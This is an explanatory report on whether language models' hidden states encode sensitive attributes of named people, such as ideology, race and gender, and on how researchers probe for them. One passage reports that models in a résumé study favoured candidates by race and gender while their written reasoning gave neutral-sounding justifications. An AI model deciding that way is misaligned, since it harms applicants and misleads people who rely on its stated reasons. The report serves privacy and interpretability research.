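# Private and Protected Attributes in Language Models' Representations of Named People

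## What it means to encode an attribute nobody asked about

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, process text by turning it into long lists of numbers. When the text names a person, those numbers can contain facts or guesses about that person that the user didn't ask for.

Incidental encoding means that an attribute is present in a model's internal numbers although neither the prompt nor the task called for it. Suppose a user types "Summarise this speech by Senator", followed by a real senator's name and a speech about highway funding. The task doesn't require the senator's politics, and the summary may not mention them, but someone who copies out the numbers the model computed at the name may still be able to place the senator on a scale from liberal to conservative. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans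 and Schein, 2025) reports the nearest published experiment, which read the ideology of members of Congress from three open models. Its prompt asked for a statement by the politician, though, which makes politics more relevant than a summary does.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes four tokens, "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). Each token starts as a fixed list of numbers, the same wherever the token occurs. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to its numbers. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, which researchers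 also call an activation or an internal representation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is 4,096 numbers long.

Each layer makes two additions:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time, and earlier research suggests that MLPs store much of the factual knowledge a model learns in training. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

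Attention in these models lets a token receive information only from the tokens before it. The senator's speech comes after the name, so anything the hidden state at the name encodes about politics must come from the few words before the name, from the name itself, or from what training left in the model's weights (the fixed numbers that define the model). Geva and colleagues found that the early MLP layers add a good deal of information to the hidden state at the last token of a name, which comes to encode many words related to the person named. This process is known as subject enrichment.

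A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can encode a senator's political position as a direction in activation space. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, so that each senator was a dot on a sheet of graph paper, with conservatives mostly towards the upper right and liberals mostly towards the lower left. An arrow from the liberal side to the conservative side is such a direction, and a senator's score is how far along it the dot lies. If the arrow is (0.8, 0.6), a senator at (2, 1) scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and one at (−1, −2) scores −2.0. A dot at (−3, 4) scores zero, as does any other dot on the line through it and the origin, because that line is at right angles to the arrow. A second arrow along that line could track something else, such as age. With 4,096 numbers, the score is a sum of 4,096 terms, and there is room for many more arrows.

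To find the direction that encodes an attribute, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier or regression, on hidden states for which the attribute is known. They then test it on people who were not in the training data. A trained probe can separate two groups better than the direction from one group's average to the other's. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) compared the two methods on tweets by members of Congress, measuring how often a random Republican tweet scores above a random Democratic one, where guessing gives 0.5. At one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the direction between the averages reached 0.715 and a trained probe reached 0.945.

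### Which attributes count as sensitive

A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person that is private or that the law protects. Two legal lists cover most of the ground. The first is in Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
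- genetic data, and biometric data that serve to identify someone
- health
- sex life and sexual orientation

The second list comes from discrimination law. It varies by country, but it usually includes race, colour, national or ethnic origin, sex, pregnancy, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and often gender identity and marital status. The two lists overlap only partly. Article 9 leaves out age and sex, and many discrimination statutes leave out political opinion. Whether either body of law applies to a list of numbers inside a model is a separate legal question.

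Neural networks were learning attributes they weren't trained to predict well before chatbots were common. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained small networks on one narrow task and then tested whether other attributes could be predicted from their internal representations. One network was trained only to tell men's faces from women's. A second model used its representations to identify the correct racial group for 62% of faces, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common group. Another network was trained to estimate Twitter users' ages from their tweets. Its representations made it possible to identify which of 151 people wrote a tweet in 38% of cases, compared with 7% for guessing.

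The face result is a little strange, since gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data. It is less surprising that a language model encodes an attribute nobody asked about, because training reinforces anything that helps predict the next word, and a senator's party helps predict the words that follow the senator's name.

### Where the attribute comes from

A probe returns the same sort of score whether the model has stored information about a person or is only inferring it, so it helps to separate the possible sources.

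The first is a stored association, a link between a person and a fact that the model learned from training text about that person. Senators, for example, appear in many voting records, interviews and encyclopedia entries, so a model trained on these texts can store many facts about them.

A model can guess a person's gender, ethnicity, age or origin from their name without knowing anything else about them. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, added instructions such as "Sign off as" plus a first name to ordinary requests for emails and job applications, choosing from the ten most common men's and women's names in the 1990 US census. These names don't refer to any particular person, so any gender a probe finds in the model's representations is a guess.

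Finally, there may be a cue elsewhere in the prompt. Tam's probes worked on the text of single tweets and did not need the author's name. Cues can also be indirect. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of what AI assistants give away about their users, includes a tax record that mentions type 1 diabetes. The test removes the diagnosis but leaves the glucose monitoring and the insulin. When records were edited this way, assistants' replies still conveyed information that supported inferring what had been removed. Because tokens cannot attend to later text, a cue can affect the hidden state at a name only if it comes before the name; otherwise, it shows up in the hidden states of later tokens.

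Real prompts mix all of these. "Senator" is a cue, the name may suggest an ethnicity, and the model may also have stored the senator's voting record. One way to separate them is to invent people. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, compared famous people with made-up ones across eight models. No training text describes a person who does not exist, so any attribute a model attaches to an invented name must be a guess or noise. They warn that a test may be picking up "knowledge, plausible inference, or arbitrary generation". The difference matters in practice because redacting a prompt removes a cue but leaves a stored association untouched for as long as the name stays in, and a guess that is right about most people called Maria can be wrong about a particular one.

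### Encoded, used, disclosed

Suppose a probe finds the senator's politics in the model's activations at the name. People often mistake this result for two other findings.

An attribute is *encoded* if a probe can read it from the hidden state. It is *used* if it changes the model's output. It is *disclosed* if someone outside can learn it.

Encoding is the weakest of these claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, points out that a hidden state can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe's success may also come partly from the probe itself. The hidden state at a name more or less identifies the person, so a large enough probe could memorise which party each person belongs to. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, quotes an earlier warning that complex probes may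 infer features the network does not use. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, tested on people who were not in the probes' training data. But a probe's failure does not show that the attribute is absent, since a more flexible probe might succeed.

The inference is stronger in the other direction. If changing the attribute changes the answer, then the hidden states must contain the attribute, or some stand-in for it, in some form, because everything the prompt contributes to the answer passes through them.

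| Case | Encoded? | Used? | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a sign-off name (Van Koevering and Field) | Yes: 72% accuracy, chance 50% | No measurable effect | Not through the style of the reply |
| Race and gender of job applicants (Karvonen and Marks) | Yes | Yes: interview rates differ by up to 12% | Hardly at all by a single decision |
| Recorded race of hospital patients (Liu and colleagues) | Yes: about 32% accuracy, chance 20% | Not established | Yes, to whoever holds the stored vector |

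Of the examples here, the sign-off names come closest to information that a model encodes but doesn't use. Van Koevering and Field could read the gender of the name from Llama 3.2 3B, yet the names made no significant difference to the length, complexity or style of the replies. However, they appear to have tested the replies on GPT-4, so the results suggest, but don't show, that a single model can encode the gender of a name without it affecting the reply.

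The evidence that models use the attributes they encode is much better for the job applicants. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the race or gender they signalled. Once the prompt included realistic details about the company, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Neutralising the race and gender directions inside the open models brought the gap below 2.5%, which ties the bias to what those models encode. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications throughout.

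A single decision also reveals very little about the applicant. Suppose a model invites 62% of Black candidates and 50% of white candidates to interview, from pools of equal size. Someone who learns only that a candidate got an interview should raise the probability that the candidate is Black from 50% to about 55%. The bias is serious, but detecting it takes hundreds of paired résumés.

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise notes from hospital stays. They averaged the hidden states across each prompt into one vector, of the sort a hospital's software might store for search. The prompt had no field for race, but a probe on these vectors could pick the patient's recorded race out of five groups about 32% of the time, presumably from cues in the notes. This is clearly better than chance, but far from certain for any one patient. A classifier that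 saw only the text of the model's summaries scored about 30%. It did equally well on summaries written by clinicians, so its score need not mean that the model was acting on race.

### Who can see what

Disclosure is always disclosure to somebody, and different people see different parts of the system.

An ordinary chatbot user sees only text. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of how to audit AI systems, calls this black-box access and ranks it as the weakest form of access to a trained model. A customer who connects their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface) may also receive token probabilities, if the provider offers them. The probabilities can reveal more than the text does. If the model completes "The senator belongs to the" with "Republican", the text is the same whether that word had a probability of 51% or 97%.

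Hidden states are visible to the company that runs the model and to anyone who downloads and runs a model with open weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this white-box access. Someone with a downloaded model can compute the hidden state for any name they type, but only from their own prompts. The operator can also record the hidden states produced by other people's prompts, including prompts that name private people. A third party may also obtain an exported vector without seeing the prompt behind it. This vector could be a single hidden state or an average of several that the operator has logged or passed on.

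Researchers' access to a model limits what they can establish about it. Black-box access is enough to show that a model uses an attribute. Karvonen and Marks found biased decisions in closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet by swapping details in résumés, but they needed open models to find and neutralise the directions responsible. Staufer and Morehouse faced a similar limit because the method they started from scores whole statements about a person by their token probabilities, and five of their eight models were available only through an API. They worked around this by supplying the first two characters of a possible answer and comparing how the model completed them.

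### Why so much of the evidence is about public figures

Studies in this area use senators because their attributes are easy to check. A probe needs correct answers for training and others for testing, and a politician's voting record supplies both. Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, supplies them for other well-known people. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) uses it to build WikiMem, a set of tests made from triples of a person, a property and a value (Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris). WikiMem covers 243 properties and adds up to four extra facts about a person when the name alone might be ambiguous. Tests of this kind cannot include people who have no Wikidata entry.

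Most people have no entry, and far less text about them than about senators reaches the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company's models may know about people with a significant presence on the public internet, such as celebrities and public figures. Private people often share their names with many others, so a fact the model has stored under a name may be about someone else. A senator's politics is about as public as a sensitive attribute can be, but researchers have no public record to check against for the attributes private people would most like to keep private, such as an illness.

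Staufer and Morehouse tested GPT-4o on 303 EU residents, whom they could ask directly. The model reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of 50 attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. A stranger could guess much of that from a name and a rough idea of where the person lives. So success with senators is good evidence that models can encode what they have learned about well-documented people, but much weaker evidence that they encode anything specific about everyone else. A probe trained on senators will return a political score for any name, and researchers can't tell from the score whether it reflects a stored fact or a guess.

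## How a name calls up facts about a person inside the model

A probe can read a senator's party from the hidden state at the senator's name only if the model has added the party to that state. Most research on how this happens builds on the 2023 experiments by Geva and colleagues, who studied how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". This sentence has a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). The team tested two open models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 such sentences that it completed correctly.

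### Three steps from a name to an answer

In their account, recalling a fact takes three steps:

1. Subject enrichment takes place in the early layers, as MLPs add information about the subject at the last token of its name.
2. Information about the relation reaches the final token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.
3. In later layers, attention heads move the attribute from the name to the final token. (Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights.)

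The evidence comes from removing parts of the computation. For token i at layer ℓ, the update equation is:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ − 1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here h is the hidden state, and a and m are the attention and MLP updates. Because the updates are added together, researchers can delete one, run the rest of the model as usual and measure how much worse its output gets.

The first method, attention knockout, stops one token from receiving information from another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. Geva and colleagues blocked the prompt's final token from attending to the name, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers, so they concluded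 that information about the relation reaches the final token before the model extracts the answer. The last token of the name mattered most. Blocking only the rest of the name usually left the prediction unchanged.

The second method, sublayer knockout, sets a or m to zero at the last token of the name for ten layers in a row. Measuring the effect on enrichment required a score for how much a hidden state encodes about its subject.

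### What the attributes rate measures

The conversion that turns a model's last hidden state into token probabilities also works, roughly, on hidden states from earlier layers. Geva and colleagues applied it at the last token of the subject's name and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. Their score, the attributes rate, is the percentage of these tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, after removing common words and fragments. For Joe Montana, the American football player, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

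The rate at the last token of the name rose through the layers to close to 50%, or about 25 of the 50 tokens. It was much lower in the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that tokens start with. The embedding of the best single token in a name averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, and averaging all the name's embeddings gave 4.1% and 11.5%. So the model adds most of this information as it runs. Deleting the early MLP updates in GPT-2 cut the rate by about 88%, while deleting attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

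This is good evidence for enrichment but weak evidence about sensitive attributes. The Wikipedia lists hold more than 1,000 words per subject, and a match doesn't have to be a fact about the person. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia and a Muslim, GPT-2's top tokens included "Buddhist" and "Thailand". "Buddhist" would count as a success if it appeared anywhere in the paragraphs that mention him. The conversion to words is also approximate, especially in early layers.

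A more specific test checks whether the right answer to a particular question is prominent before anyone asks it. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, built a readout from the prompt "X is known for", which names no relation. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the readout's top five words included the right sport for 36% of athletes and the right occupation for 12% of people, but the father's or mother's name for only about 1%. The attributes rate was also a poor guide to which facts are easy to read. For each type of fact, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's answer from the hidden state at the name. Across types of fact, the correlation between the attributes rate and the formula's success was negative or close to zero in all seven models they tested.

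An attribute can be encoded in the hidden state even if it is missing from the top few words of the readout. Gender, for example, is not what people are known for, and it was not prominent in the readout. Yet the linear formula matched the model's answer about a name's gender 29 percentage points more often than gender's prominence predicted. Rohweder and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that there were only two possible answers, but they also accept that their prompt can miss attributes that are well encoded. The same could be true of religion or health, which is one reason to train a probe for the specific attribute.

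### Does enrichment happen in newer models?

GPT-2 and GPT-J are old models, and neither is a chatbot. Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the knockouts on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), using 100 correctly completed sentences. They found the same reliance on early MLPs in the GPT family and in most of Meta's LLaMA models. Early attention also mattered in Alibaba's Qwen models and in most of the DeepSeek models built on them.

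It is hard to say how much attention matters in Qwen, because two of the researchers' tests gave conflicting results. In the first, they corrupted the output of the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, this removed 84% of the measured effect for the MLP and 8% for attention. In the second, they deleted attention's output completely over five early layers, and the share of related words fell sharply. The researchers trust the second result more, since information can bypass a single corrupted attention layer. Attention must contribute in any case, since it has to bring "Piet", "ro" and "Men" together at "nea" before the MLPs have a whole name to process.

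Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, seems to strengthen enrichment. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) found a higher attributes rate in all ten instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7b they tested than in the original. The rates peaked at about 30%, and the researchers attribute the higher rates in the 2023 experiments to different Wikipedia passages and prompts. They also worded the prompts differently for the tuned and untuned models, so some of the increase may come from the wording.

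### Why a question cannot affect a name that comes before it

Suppose one user types "Marie Curie was born in" and another types "Marie Curie was raised in the religion of". The hidden state at the last token of "Curie" is the same at every layer in both cases.

To see why, start before the first layer, where each token's numbers depend only on the token itself and its position. In layer 1, attention at the end of "Curie" can read the hidden states of that token and the ones before it, and the MLP reads only that token's. The result therefore depends only on the text up to "Curie". Layer 2 reads the results of layer 1 at the same positions, so the same is true of layer 2, and so on up the stack. In symbols, if t₁, t₂, … are the tokens of the prompt, then

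h(i, ℓ) = F(t₁, …, tᵢ)

for some function F that the weights of the first ℓ layers define. The tokens after i don't appear in it.

If the name comes before the question, the model can't limit enrichment to what the question needs, because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. The hidden state at "Curie" therefore encodes the same information about her religion whether the question is about her religion or her birthplace. Training can only favour attributes that tend to be useful after a name. This holds for any decoder-only transformer, the type behind nearly all chatbots, regardless of its size, its training or whether attention or MLPs do the enriching. It doesn't hold for models such as BERT, which read text in both directions.

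We can't tell from this argument which attributes those are. Even if a model can answer a question about Curie's religion, her religion may not be in the hidden state at her name, because later layers can supply part of the answer. Geva and colleagues looked at cases in which attention had moved the right answer to the final token, and found that the answer had ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the hidden state at the name. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, they found an attention head whose own weights linked a token of the name to the answer.

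Some links in these heads connect pieces of names to nationalities. One head in GPT-2 links "oglu" to "Turkish", "Tsuk" to "Japanese", and "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". Such a link applies to anyone whose name contains the fragment, even if the model has never seen text about them. This is what a name-based guess would look like inside a model, and it doesn't require the early layers to have stored anything about the individual.

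### What changes when the question comes first

When the question comes before the name, as in "What was the religion of Marie Curie?", the hidden state at the name can depend on the question. A model could then in principle add only her religion to that state. The same is true when a name follows "Summarise this speech by Senator". The evidence on whether models do this is indirect.

Geva and colleagues split their sentences by word order and found that information moved from the name to the final token in the same range of layers for both orders. But they didn't compare what the hidden state at the name contained in each order.

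Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) noticed that early layers respond little to earlier context, as they describe in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how models recall facts. For example, adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" made little difference to the hidden state. In the fifth post, they tested this on ordinary text by deleting everything except the last five tokens and comparing the hidden states with the originals. The two were similar in the early layers and diverged gradually up to about layer 10. Since much of enrichment happens early, a question that came well before the name should have only a modest effect on enrichment. But the last five tokens of a short question could easily include "religion of Marie Curie", so this test would not remove the relation.

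Rohweder and colleagues used a prompt with the name first for their readout, but they fitted the linear formulas to prompts in which eight worked examples of the relation came before the name. Facts that were prominent without a question also tended to be easy to read after the examples, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 types of fact in OLMo 3 7B. This is another hint that enrichment is much the same in both orders, although a correlation can't rule out some selection.

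My best reading of this would be that putting the question first weakens enrichment of unrelated attributes a little, if at all.

### Heads that extract the same attribute whatever the question

Selection could still happen at the third step, when attention heads extract the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that this selection is only partial. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model, and a small set of handwritten prompts. For each attention head, they calculated how much it raised or lowered the score of each possible next word, and which words of the prompt the effect came from.

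Some attention heads, called subject heads, draw almost entirely on the name and extract the same attributes whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head for sports still raises the score of "basketball". The same head extracts no sport for Stephen Hawking. Relation heads respond to "country" by raising the scores of many countries, regardless of who the subject is. Mixed heads do some of both, and MLPs at the final token also raise the scores of many answers of the right type.

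The right answer gets the highest score because these contributions add up. Suppose the prompt is "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of". If subject heads add 2 points each to "basketball", "Lakers" and "USA", and relation heads add 2 points each to "basketball", "tennis" and "golf", then "basketball" has 4 points and the other four words have 2 each. The heads therefore also raise the scores of wrong answers, and Chughtai and colleagues found irrelevant attributes of the subject among the top few candidates for the next word.

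If a model had a subject head for religion, a question about a politician's birthplace would also make the politician's religion slightly more likely as the next word. This effect would rarely appear in the text of the answer, but it might appear in the token probabilities. The experiments covered attributes such as sports and countries, so whether such heads exist for religion or health is an open question.

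### Names the model recognises and names it doesn't

Models also encode whether they recognise a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied this with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few active features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

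In two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, researchers found some features that were active at the last token of known names and others that were active at the last token of unknown ones. For example, the known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity feature to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states of the smallest Gemma chat model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 test questions. Adding the known-entity direction led it to invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The unknown-entity feature also reduced later heads' attention to the name, which makes it harder for those heads to extract information from it. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

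Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and known-entity features switch that default off. The model may make something up when a name, such as Andrej Karpathy (an AI researcher), is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact it needs.

This is mildly reassuring for people with little web presence, because their names should tend to activate the unknown-entity feature, so models should extract less from them and refuse more often. However, a refusal doesn't show that the model has stored nothing. Ferrando and colleagues made the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player whose details were still in its weights. An unfamiliar name can also suggest a gender or an ethnicity, which a probe may be able to read from the hidden state even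 if later heads ignore it. The experiments left out names about which the model got just one fact right, a group that probably includes many local politicians and minor academics.

The features respond to names, and several people can share a name or part of one. When Rohweder and colleagues looked up the actor Barry Sobel, the top five words in their readout included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust". They think the model had confused him with Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. But the model may instead have been guessing from the surname, which would produce much the same words. Either way, it associates Barry Sobel with a religion for reasons unrelated to him.

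### Attributes that come from the prompt

A prompt can also supply facts about people who weren't in the model's training data. If the prompt contains "Alice is tall", the model has to connect the trait to the right person, which researchers call binding. Because the trait comes after the name in this example, the model can represent it only at the later tokens.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for traits bound to individual characters in Qwen3-32B. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Each description was four sentences long and implied one trait out of 15, such as patience or bravery. A probe on the hidden states at the full stops could identify the current character's trait almost perfectly, and usually the previous character's trait as well. The model encoded the two in largely separate directions, so a single hidden state could represent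 both characters' traits without mixing them up.

In an experiment by Bogdan and Lindsey, the prompt listed characters ("Alice is tall. Bob is cool.") and the model had to name the tall one. They replaced hidden states with ones from a version of the list in which two characters had swapped traits. Replacing the states at Alice's tokens changed the answer, but replacing those at Bob's tokens had no effect, even though they also encode that Alice is tall. The model did use the information at Bob's tokens for other questions, such as who came after Alice and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) likewise found that models keep track of facts in a prompt by the order in which they appear.

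Newer models may be able to do more with this information. Qwen3-32B did little better than chance on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which seem to require the model to bind two people to one word. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got most of them right.

The traits in these experiments belonged to fictional characters, but the mechanism doesn't seem specific to fiction. If a hospital note describes one patient's illness and then turns to another patient, the hidden states for the later text may still encode the first patient's illness, even if the model never confuses the two patients in its answers.

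## Reading attributes of named people from hidden states

Researchers usually train a probe to find out whether a model encodes an attribute. The procedure is simple, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting a good score.

### Training and testing a probe

Researchers start with a few hundred people whose attribute is on record, such as members of Congress with known votes. They put each name into the same prompt, run the model, and save the numbers at one chosen layer and token. Each person then has a list of numbers, x, and a label, y. The researchers randomly split the people into a training group and a test group, fit the probe on the training group, and check how well it predicts the test group's labels.

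If the attribute lies on a scale, the usual probe is a ridge regression. It predicts y with a weighted sum θ·x, and it chooses the weights θ that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The sum is the total squared error over the training group. The other term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because a probe with 128 weights and 276 training examples (the sizes in the main study below) can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. The fitted weights are also the probe's direction in activation space.

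For a yes-or-no attribute, researchers often use logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x + b))

With b = 0, the two imaginary senators who scored 2.2 and −2.0 on the liberal-to-conservative arrow would have 90% and 12% probabilities of being conservative.

Testing a probe on new people matters because its only information about a senator it wasn't trained on is the numbers the model computed for that senator. If the probe places the senator correctly, those numbers must reflect some fact or guess about the senator.

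In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes of this kind to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from their names. The dates of historical figures aren't sensitive, but the same method can be applied to any attribute with reliable labels, including sensitive ones.

### What a high score can hide

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on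 the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26 points. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra flexibility raised accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but let the probe memorise many more of the random ones. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points against 26.0.

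For named people, a simpler defence is to split the data by person, so that nobody appears in both training and test data. Hewitt and Liang point out that memorising only helps with words that occur in both, so a probe that has memorised individuals can only guess on the test data. Splitting by prompt is not enough, because prompts that mention the same senator may land in both groups, and the probe can then recognise the senator and repeat the label.

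*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because giving each word a fixed random tag creates a trivial task unlike natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. It also argues for using the most complex probe available, since that gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states hold. A simple probe is better for studying how a model organises what it has learned. But someone who has obtained a hidden state and wants to know a person's religion will use any probe that works, so a privacy audit should try both simple and flexible probes and test them all on people who were not in the probes' training data.

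Even when the data are split by person, a probe may be reading something correlated with the attribute. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), a study of models' step-by-step reasoning, shows one way to check. The researchers trained probes to tell which hidden states would lead a model to the right answer. Earlier steps succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting the step. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among hidden states from the same step and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases in the main results, across Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for politicians would be to shuffle ideology scores among members of the same party.

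Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the model encodes an attribute, not that the model uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov attributes this limitation to researchers training the probe separately from the model. He describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained a model on data where a property never varied, making it useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations.

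### Reading ideology from the names of members of Congress

Kim and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of a sensitive attribute of named people. Their labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from roll-call votes. Lawmakers who usually vote together get similar scores, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The sample of 552 people covered the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including replacements and non-voting delegates, as well as the president.

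The model was instructed to generate a statement by the person, who was described only as "a politician in the United States". Its reply was prefilled with "In 2019, [name] said that". Neither the prompt nor the prefilled text mentioned a party, state or policy.

The team ran this prompt through three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B. They probed the output of each attention head separately rather than whole hidden states. Llama 2, for example, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it needed 1,024 probes, each taking 128 numbers as input. The team took these outputs at the end of the prompt, so they capture what attention has carried forward from the name by the time the model is about to write. This happens after subject enrichment, which takes place at the name itself.

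For each head, the team trained a ridge regression on half the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They scored the predictions by Spearman rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the lawmakers with the true order. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Best head, linear probe | Best head, non-linear probe | Average of 32 best heads | Best head, shuffled labels |
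|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.152 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.140 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.156 |

Many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8, so the result doesn't depend on a single head that scored well by chance. The non-linear probes did little or no better than the linear ones, which suggests that the information the probes read lies along a direction. The choice of λ also made little difference. The best result for Llama 2 stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 as λ ranged from 0 to 1,000.

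The correlation of 0.15 from shuffled labels is about what chance would produce. With 276 people in each test group, a useless probe's correlation, averaged over the two groups, typically differs from zero by about 0.04. The highest of 1,024 such averages should be roughly 0.14. The results with real labels are far higher.

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so the models could have memorised them. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on lawmakers, without further training, to 400 American news outlets. The prompt now started the reply with the outlet's name and "reported that". The labels came from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels rate articles from left to right. The averaged predictions of the 32 best heads correlated with these labels at 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. Memorised voting scores wouldn't help to place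 an outlet such as Fox News on a left-right scale, so the probes must have found something more general.

### How much of the result is party?

A probe could predict American politicians' ideology scores well by detecting only their party, because the two parties' scores barely overlap. Suppose the parties are equal in size and every Republican scores to the right of every Democrat, which is nearly true of this Congress. If the politicians' ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12. The party averages are 1/4 and 3/4, so party alone accounts for a variance of 1/16, or three quarters of the total.

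Ranking lawmakers by party alone, with all Democrats tied and all Republicans tied, would therefore give a rank correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87, with their true scores. That is slightly better than the probe on the best single head in any of the three models.

This doesn't mean the probes detect only party. A probe gives every lawmaker a different score, so it can't produce ties. If it put everyone in the right party but ordered the members of each party at random, it would reach only 0.75. More generally, for a probe that separates the parties perfectly,

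overall correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × w

where w is the rank correlation within parties. An overall correlation of 0.85 requires a w of about 0.4, or more if the probe puts some people in the wrong party. So the heads probably do carry some information about who is more liberal or conservative than their party colleagues, but a correlation of 0.4 is much less impressive than one of 0.85.

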